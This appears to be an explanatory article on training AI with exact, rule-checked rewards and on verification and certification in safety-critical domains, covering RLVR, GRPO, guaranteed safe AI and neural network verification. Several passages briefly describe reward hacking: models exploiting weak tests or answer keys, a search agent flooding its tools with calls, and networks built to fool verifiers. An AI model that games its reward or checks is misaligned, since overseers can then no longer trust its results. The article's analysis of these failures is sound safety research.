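# Exact, rule-checkable rewards and the certification of AI in safety-critical domains

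## What an exact check is, and what certification asks for

An exact check is a program that applies fixed rules to an AI system or its output and always returns the same verdict on the same input. A script that checks a model's arithmetic against an answer key is an exact check, and so is a proof checker that works through ten thousand lines of logic. Developers of large language models now train on such verdicts, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model. Engineers who write software for aircraft and cars also use exact checks, as part of the case they present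 to a regulator. The tools overlap a good deal, but developers need a training signal from a check, whereas regulators need to know whether a product is safe.

### Verdicts and their errors

A verifier is whatever produces a verdict used as a reward or as evidence. It may be an exact check or a learned judge, which is a second AI model that assesses the output.

An exact check works from a specification, a written, machine-readable statement of what an output or system must satisfy. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output list be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification mistakenly omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification states and what its writers or the public want.

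A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). In Gupta and Joshi's example of a false negative, a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". What counts as wrong depends on what the designer wanted. If valid reasoning matters, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive when the verifier accepts it.

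A false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts. Users mostly want to know what share of the accepted outputs is wrong, and the two figures can be very different. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) ran a small Qwen model on TACO, a collection of programming problems. The public tests caught 87.9% of the model's wrong programs, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong because the model wrote so few correct ones.

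A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this point about MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with three tests each. A wrong program that passes a task's three tests will pass them every time.

A method for proving systems safe is sound if every system it declares safe is safe, and complete if it can settle every case. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) allow a method three answers: true, false and unknown. *FAME* (2026), which applies such methods to neural networks, shows why "unknown" is needed. A common technique computes a range that is certain to contain every output the network could give. If the whole range lies within the safety limit, the network is safe. If the range is wider than necessary and extends past the limit, the network may still be safe, but the method cannot prove it, so a sound method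 has to answer "unknown". By contrast, a program that searches for a counterexample for an hour and declares the network safe if it finds none is complete, because it always reaches a verdict, but unsound, because it can miss a counterexample.

### From answer match to proof

Exact checks differ greatly in how much a pass shows. The simplest, the answer match, compares a model's final answer with a key. A pass shows that this one answer agrees with the key, but it does not show how the model reached it or whether the key is right.

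A developer can apply a format or schema rule without an answer key, even to outputs for which nobody knows the correct answer. Passing shows only that the output has the required form, such as a date in the date field and a dose between two limits. The content can still be wrong, as when a prescription passes every such rule but names the wrong drug.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the program behaves correctly on those inputs. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, a university lecture, describes the flaw in Intel's Pentium processor that made about one in 9 billion random divisions inaccurate and cost Intel about $500 million. A million random tests would have had roughly one chance in 9,000 of exposing it.

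A simulator score measures how a system behaves over time in a program that imitates its surroundings, for example, how often a simulated car leaves its lane. A pass shows that the system stayed within the limit in the scenarios the simulator ran. It does not show that the system would do so in other scenarios, or that the simulator resembles a real road. The score is exact only if the simulator fixes its random numbers in advance, so that a repeated run gives the same result.

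Exhaustive enumeration tests every input in a given set, so it leaves no gaps between test cases. A pass shows that the property holds for the whole set, but not what happens outside the set or whether the property was the right one to check. The method only works when the set is small enough. A computer can quickly test all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers, which is too many for any computer to test.

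Model checking does something similar for systems that change over time. Katoen defines it as an automated technique that takes a finite-state model of a system and a formal property, and systematically checks whether the property holds in that model. In one of his examples, three small programs share a number x, which should always stay between 0 and 200. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. Suppose x is 200 and the subtracting program has just checked that x is above 0. If the third program resets x to 0 before the subtraction happens, x becomes −1. A tester could run the programs for days without hitting that order of events, but a model checker works through all the orders and prints the one that fails. Katoen reports that model checking found several subtle flaws of this sort in code for NASA's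 Curiosity rover that had been through 145 reviews. A pass shows that no reachable state of the model breaks the property, but the model may not match the real system, which Katoen lists among the technique's weaknesses.

A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Somebody writes a statement and an argument for it in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The result, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains, is the same on every machine that runs the same software. A pass shows that the formal statement follows from its hypotheses, and leaves open whether the statement expresses what people meant and whether the hypotheses hold in the world. (The kernel itself has to be right as well. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that a bug which let it accept a proof of "False"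 would let it accept a proof of anything.)

So even the strongest check has a specification gap. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, which describes the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, begins by warning that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook may change its meaning without anyone noticing. If a translator writes hypotheses that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof checker accepts a worthless proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their offshoots, and reported 398 faults that a program could confirm. Some of the audited collections are copies of one another, so the figure is not an error rate, but it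 does show that experts get formal statements wrong fairly often.

Nobody can write down rules for checking much of what people want from AI, such as a fair summary or a kind and clear reply to a worried patient. For these tasks, developers use a learned judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge scores one by one. The rubric makes the judge's scores easier to inspect, but a model still scores each criterion, and models fail in ways that nobody has listed. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

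Exact checks and learned judges also differ in what a rejection means. If every right answer must pass a certain test, an output that fails it is wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that a learned judge offers no such guarantee, since it may reject a good answer, and we can only learn how often it does by measuring. A better judge would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would not fix a rubric that lists the wrong criteria.

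### Sample, system, output

The value of a pass also depends on what was checked. During training, each check covers one attempt at one problem by a model that is still changing. A developer can collect millions of these passes and still have none for the finished model, which has different internal settings from the versions that produced them and will face other problems.

A check on a whole trained system covers all inputs of some kind. A typical property for an image classifier f is robustness around a given image x\*: f gives the same label to x\* and to every image x within a small distance ε of it (‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε). This requires a proof, because no number of samples could establish it. But the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. In one standard number format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, and in a more precise format as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks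 that detect such details of the machine and change their behaviour accordingly, which fooled every verifier the team tested.

The object can also be a single output in use, which a program checks before anyone acts on it. The program needs no information about the model. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), a project in which AI agents produced proofs, explains that the kernel applies the same rules whether a human or an agent wrote the proof. A pass covers only the proof that was checked. A model could fail nine checks out of ten and still do no harm if users received only the outputs that passed.

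### What certification asks for

Certification is a formal finding by a regulator or accredited body that a product meets the applicable requirements. The seL4 project distinguishes it from verification, which builds confidence that a system behaves as intended. Certification assesses the system against an existing standard, and verification is usually a key requirement among others.

The requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, grades a hazard by how severe the injury would be, how likely people are to be exposed to it, and whether the driver could prevent it. Aviation software has levels from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it may kill people and destroy the aircraft. Higher grades require more evidence, and near the top the standards call for formal methods, though perhaps less strictly than people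 assume. Katoen's lecture lists formal methods as required for autonomous vehicles at the highest car grade. The seL4 project examines ISO 26262 in more detail and finds that it only recommends them, and that a company can meet the recommendation by testing against a formal specification.

An applicant also has to state the conditions under which its evidence holds. The operational design domain is the set of declared conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless shuttle, these might be mapped roads, daylight and low speed. Evidence from within that domain gives the regulator no reason to trust the shuttle in snow at night.

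An argument connects all this evidence. The applicant claims that the product is safe enough under the declared conditions, splits that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with tests, analyses, proofs, service records or an account of how the team worked. An assessor can then challenge the weakest part. Even the seL4 proofs, which are about as strong as software evidence gets, depend on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including the correctness of some 340 lines of assembly code on one family of processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware. Somebody has to justify those assumptions by other means, and the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires this. The project has an obvious interest in presenting its proofs as more than any standard requires, but it concedes that using seL4 "does not automatically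 solve all security objectives".

A proof certificate is a mathematical object that establishes a property and that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust the person or model that found the proof. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) supplies Lean certificates for nine open conjectures that it credits a model with settling, and works out several of the counterexamples so that readers can check them by hand. Certification, despite the similar name, rests on the judgement of an institution that is accountable for it, including its judgement of how much risk the public should bear. A program cannot check that judgement about risk, but a proof certificate can be part of the evidence the institution considers.

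People who want to rely on AI where failures can hurt someone seek grounds for trust in exact rewards during training, proofs about the trained system, checks on every output, and certification based on process and statistical evidence. They disagree about which safety properties can be written as exact checks, whether passing a check is still evidence once a model has trained against it, what rule-checked rewards have achieved in regulated work, and what a regulator can accept.

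## The case for training on exact checks

Exact rewards avoid a problem with rewards learned from human preferences. To train a chatbot on those preferences, a developer asks people to compare pairs of answers, fits a second neural network (the reward model) to predict their choices, and then trains the chatbot to score well with that network. Because the reward model only approximates what people like, training for high scores also produces answers that score well but that people would dislike. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that a deterministic check "eliminates the proxy gap of learned rewards", where the proxy is the network that stands in for human judgement.

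Exact rewards should also be harder to hack. Reward hacking happens when a trained model raises its measured reward while the result its designers wanted stalls or gets worse. An exact check has no learned reward model to exploit. A model can still exploit a faulty answer key or a thin test suite, but an engineer can read the key or the tests to look for the fault. Nobody can do that with the millions of numbers inside a learned reward model.

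A program also marks answers far faster and more cheaply than people do. Because its verdicts are repeatable, an auditor with a log of the model's answers could recompute every reward the model received. The method still relies on some human labels, since somebody had to write the answers to the maths problems, but they wrote them only once, and nobody has to judge the model's attempts. Training still takes a lot of computing. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, reports 65 hours on eight graphics processors for its smallest model and 46 hours on 256 of them for its largest.

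### Rewards from temporal logic

Engineers tried to derive rewards from written rules before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In robotics and control, reinforcement learning lets an agent discover by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time, and an engineer usually writes the reward by hand. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate argue in *Towards verifiable and safe model-free reinforcement learning* that the technique has yet to succeed in safety-critical settings largely because engineers lack formal ways to state requirements and guarantee that the agent meets them. To address this, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) generate the reward mechanically from a written rule in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*.

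They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds "next" and "until" to the usual "and" and "not", and from these one can build "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). Take a hospital delivery robot that must keep visiting the pharmacy, keep visiting the ward, and never enter the stairwell:

□◇pharmacy ∧ □◇ward ∧ □¬stairwell

The combination □◇ means that at every moment another visit still lies ahead, so the robot can never stop going back.

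An algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as events happen. Hasanbeig and colleagues use a type called a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run keeps returning to certain sets of states for ever. The robot's automaton would have one such set for the pharmacy, one for the ward, and a dead end for the stairwell. During training the agent keeps track of its own position and of the automaton's state. It also keeps a list, the accepting frontier, of the sets it still has to visit:

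reward = r_p if the action takes the automaton into a set on the list, and r_n otherwise

Here r_p is positive and r_n is zero or close to it. Both sets start on the list. When the robot reaches the pharmacy, it earns r_p and the pharmacy comes off the list, so waiting there earns nothing more. Reaching the ward then earns a reward and puts the pharmacy back on the list. The robot can keep earning rewards only by going back and forth, as the rule requires. If it enters the stairwell, the automaton can never accept the run, and the attempt ends.

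When the world has a finite number of states, Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the behaviour earning the most expected reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula, given a suitable setting for how much later rewards count. The algorithm estimates that likelihood while it learns, and the estimate serves as the certificate. If the robot cannot satisfy the formula, the method settles on the behaviour that visits as many of the required sets as possible. These guarantees hold in the limit of endless training. For continuous quantities, such as a drone's position, the method needs neural networks and the proofs no longer apply, although in experiments it still found behaviour that satisfied the formula where any existed. The strongest argument for exact checks, that maximising the reward provably leads to satisfying the formula, therefore stops at about the point where neural networks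 are needed. Language models are well beyond that point, and the evidence for them is experimental.

### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

*Tulu 3* took the standard recipe for training on human preferences and replaced the reward model with a function v that checks the answer. Training maximises, on average over prompts x and responses y,

v(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The team used 29,946 prompts. Half came from two collections of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and half were instructions with constraints that a program can check. The scores before and after this stage, for models with 8 billion and 70 billion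 parameters, were:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Average of six safety tests | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These gains are modest and appear on the tasks that had exact checks. In a side experiment, adding a reward model's scores to the exact reward made results noisier, and the exact reward alone did better on GSM8K. The researchers also found that the overall average usually dropped as the model moved further from its starting point, so even with an exact reward they had to decide when to stop training.

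In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took the method further with R1-Zero, a model that skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been extended, reports that DeepSeek trained the model only on rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format, and avoided neural reward models to prevent reward hacking. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% before training to 77.9% after, according to a summary of the company's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

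The better-known R1 model, which also learned from worked examples, reached 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek's earlier chat model. R1-Zero is cleaner evidence for exact rewards, because training on them was the only change between its two scores. R1 went through four stages: imitation of worked examples, reinforcement learning on rules alone, more imitation, and a last round of reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, DeepSeek brought back learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in that last round, so the best-known success of rule-checked training still relied on a learned model to judge safety.

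Other developers followed quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes an outside researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". Nature Asia's press summary lists limits that DeepSeek's researchers reported: the model sometimes mixed languages, it had not improved much at software engineering, and making the reward reliable needed more work. By July 2026 the method was common enough for a practitioner's manual, Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which is mostly about runs that failed. Verma divides the training that follows pre-training into three kinds: imitation teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement "against a *program*". Verma ran everything on one or a few graphics processors, so a small team can now use the method.

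### How GRPO turns verdicts into training

Training needs an algorithm to turn verdicts into changes to the model. The usual one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier mathematics model. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra network, called a critic, to predict how well the model will do, and then favours responses that beat the prediction. GRPO has no critic and instead compares the model's attempts at the same prompt with one another.

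1. The model writes a group of G responses.
2. The verifier gives each response i a reward r_i, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm computes the advantage of each response, which is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations: A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + δ). The small constant δ prevents division by zero.
4. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in response i receives the same advantage A_i. Training makes the tokens more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.
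5. A limit called clipping keeps each step small. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises min(ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_i). With ε = 0.2, the model gets no further credit for raising a token's probability by more than 20%.

Many versions also subtract a KL penalty like the one in Tülu 3.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The positive and negative advantages cancel exactly across the group, so the algorithm only ever learns which attempts were better than the others. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a variant of the algorithm, notes that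 this convention affects the result.)

If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups, so it often learns nothing from the problems it has the most left to learn from. The survey that praised exact checks for closing the proxy gap acknowledges this drawback, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* identifies partial credit that a program can verify as the main thing missing.

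Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies the advantage of rare successes, which is +2.65 when one response in eight passes and +1.73 for each when two pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, but then rare successes on hard questions count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from. Other variants change different steps. Verma credits DAPO with loosening the upper limit on clipping and choosing prompts better. Verma also credits GSPO with applying the ratio ρ to whole responses, which stopped training from collapsing in models that route each token through a few specialised sub-networks.

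Step 4 matters most for anyone who hopes to rely on the reasoning, because a response that makes an error on line three but still reaches the right answer gets the same positive advantage on that line as on every other line.

### Computing the reward

For mathematics, the verifier checks whether the model's answer matches the correct one. On GSM8K problems, Tülu 3's verifier took the last number in the response as the answer. Answers that can be written in several forms are harder to match, and developers now use libraries such as Math-Verify, which *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes as the typical rule-based function.

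For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests and gives a reward if they pass. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all* describes DeepSeek's version as a reward of 1 for a correct solution to a maths or coding problem and 0 otherwise. For formal proofs, the reward depends on whether the proof checker's kernel accepts the proof, and the kernel checks the whole argument, not just its last line.

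Checkable instructions need a separate function for each kind of constraint. If a prompt asks for a reply under 100 words with no commas, one function counts words and another looks for commas. Tülu 3 combined such constraints with ordinary requests.

Some models make tool calls, such as running a search or a calculator, partway through an answer. A program can check each call, for instance that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types, or it can check only the outcome. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools on maths problems, uses a rule-based verifier to give one reward to the entire sequence of reasoning and calls. The designer then does not have to decide in advance what a good call looks like, but the calls are left unsupervised. Verma reports that a search agent flooded its tools with calls when no part of the reward concerned its behaviour.

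### Whether safety guardrails survive

Fine-tuning a model for one skill often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. Cho, Song and colleagues conclude in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study published by Amazon, that exact rewards avoid this problem, which would give them an advantage beyond maths scores.

The study compares eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, with their versions before fine-tuning. Six had gone through RLVR, five on maths and one on code, and two had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The researchers gave the models about 1,400 harmful prompts from five collections, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harm. One learned judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, and another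 classified it as harmful or not. There is no exact check for harmfulness, so this evidence for exact rewards itself depends on learned judges. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after SFT.

The averages hide a good deal. On I-BeaverTails, the largest of the five collections with 1,000 prompts, the shares of harmful answers that Cho and colleagues report were:

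| Starting model | Fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
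| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised maths model that initially gave harmful answers to most of these prompts and so had few safeguards to lose. The other four RLVR models all got slightly worse. In the 32-billion-parameter model, which initially gave the fewest harmful answers, such answers increased by more than half, more than the reported margins of error would explain.

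The comparison with SFT is also uneven. The 32-billion-parameter RLVR model barely improved at maths, going from 81.6% to 82.2% on a 500-problem test, while the SFT models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. Training that hardly changes a model's skill might also leave its refusals mostly unchanged. A fairer test would compare the two methods at equal gains in skill. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence for the researchers' case because its score on the same maths test rose from 64.6% to 78.2% with only a two-point rise in harmful answers.

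Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. They treat the model as choosing among possible paths r through an answer to a prompt x, each with some chance g(r) of success and some chance s(r) of being safe. The best model under the RLVR objective then reweights the starting model's paths:

p\*(r | x) ∝ p_ref(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β)

The share of safe answers therefore changes by the covariance of s(r) and exp(g(r)/β), divided by the average of exp(g(r)/β). If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and the share does not change. The same holds if a harmful request can never earn a maths reward, because g is then the same for every path.

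The mathematics is right, but it treats each prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. This sharing, which the theory leaves out, is presumably how harmless fine-tuning data damage refusals. The fallback bound for cases without independence, the square root of the χ² divergence, is loose. The 7-billion-parameter runs used β = 0.0001, at which the ideal model keeps almost only successful paths. On a prompt where one path in five succeeds, the bound then allows the share of safe answers to change by 2, although no share can change by more than 1. Some current work, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* and *PreFT* (2026), a study of more efficient fine-tuning, drops the KL penalty altogether.

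Tülu 3, built on Meta's Llama models, gives a small outside check. Its safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5 in the smaller model and from 89.0 to 88.3 in the larger. Together, the results support a narrower claim than Cho and colleagues make. Rewarding correct maths and code seems to erode a model's safety training much less than imitating long worked solutions does, but it still erodes it somewhat, so safety tests are still needed afterwards.

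### Random rewards

The argument so far assumes that when scores rise under an exact reward, the check caused the rise. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave reason to doubt this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its responses were correct. Its score on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards were based on the true answers. On these figures, most of the gain did not depend on the check being right.

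Shao and colleagues traced the gains from random rewards to clipping. Random rewards give every response the same expected advantage, zero, so without clipping the pushes should cancel out over time. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, and training drifts towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to work through problems by writing computer code, even with no way to run it, and it is more accurate when it writes code. Random rewards made it write code more often. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, random rewards stopped producing reliable gains.

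So the result depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models, which lack the habit, gained little or nothing from the same random rewards. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during its original training, because it could often complete a problem word for word from its opening part. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and on those only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

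These replies support the claim that exact checks can teach something, but not every reported gain. Much of the published evidence comes from Qwen models, including all the models in the safety study by Cho and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 63.6% to 80.2% on the 500-problem test. That gain is within the range that random rewards have produced on the same model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that the method works where answers can be verified, but argues that gains in "reasoning" should count as provisional until researchers run proper controls. Verma argues more bluntly, in a chapter headed "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", that training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do.

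The developer of a safety-critical product might want just this greater reliability. But to attribute it to the check, the developer needs a second training run that is identical except for random rewards, and test problems written after the model's training data were collected. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when trained on exact checks, only 7.7 more than when trained on random rewards.

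## The case for proving properties of the trained system

However well a model did in training, tests of the trained model only sample its behaviour and can miss rare failures. In a safety-critical system, such a failure could kill people. A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to test.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the broadest version of this case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Counting failures works better where conditions stay the same. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. (This is a little generous, since at 95% confidence a million miles without an intervention rule out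 only rates above about three per million.) But the estimate no longer holds if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their alternative guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
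- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It may produce a proof certificate or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

For an AI system that sets insulin doses, the world model might be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges for whatever doctors do not know about the patient. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to stay below one in a million. Without the world model, an engineer could still prove that the system never orders more than ten units, but not that ten units are safe, because that depends on the patient.

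Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. The scale for world models runs from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5, which requires the specification to hold in every possible world. In between are simulators that nobody can inspect (level 1) and causal models that experts have fully audited (level 3). Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would cover everything humans might want. Engineers can already write level 3 specifications, which state limited properties by hand, and the proofs described below all use roughly this kind.

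Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is correct, but it weakens quickly as n grows. With ε at one in a thousand, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, and keeping it at 99% over those steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

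They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a model good enough to make one plan work may be far too rough to rule out every harmful side effect. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. Because nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, they suggest listing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

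The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the idea into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in places such as energy networks. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped choosing a team for the programme's machine-learning strand because he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into mathematical tools in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

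ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Most of the new effort therefore goes into proofs about software that AI helps to write. ARIA's stated reasons for the changes do not include a failure of proofs about AI systems. Still, the programme is due to end in 2027 and may not produce the demonstration it was set up to give, in which a frontier AI runs something critical under a quantitative guarantee.

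### Proving a property of one network

Proofs about trained neural networks are older than this programme and much narrower. The engineer supplies a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, and wants to know whether Q(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, explain that many tools turn the question round and look for an input that satisfies

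P(x) ∧ ¬Q(N(x))

Any such input is a counterexample. If the tool can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

The search is feasible because networks consist of simple parts. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and in many networks it then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can find its largest value.

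Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 0.6. The two ReLUs give four cases:

| ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | Possible x | y | Can y exceed 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.5 | No, x would have to exceed 1.1 |
| off | on | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 − x | No, x would have to be below −0.1 |
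| on | on | only 0.5 | 0 | No |
| off | off | only 0.5 | 0 | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all infinitely many values of x. The method is exact, but every extra ReLU doubles the number of cases.

In 2017, Guy Katz and four colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that avoids most of this work. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting the solver temporarily break the rule that links a ReLU's input to its output. The solver then repairs the broken links one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repair, and many never need splitting.

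The team tried Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLUs, so a full list of cases for one network would have about 2 × 10^90 entries. The five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs score five possible instructions, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property requires that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now includes 186 questions about these networks and allows 116 seconds for each.

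Most of the speedup since then has come from bound propagation, which pushes a range of values through the network instead of checking cases one by one. In the small example, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, as does ReLU(0.5 − x). Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6, because the method bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same x and cannot both be large.

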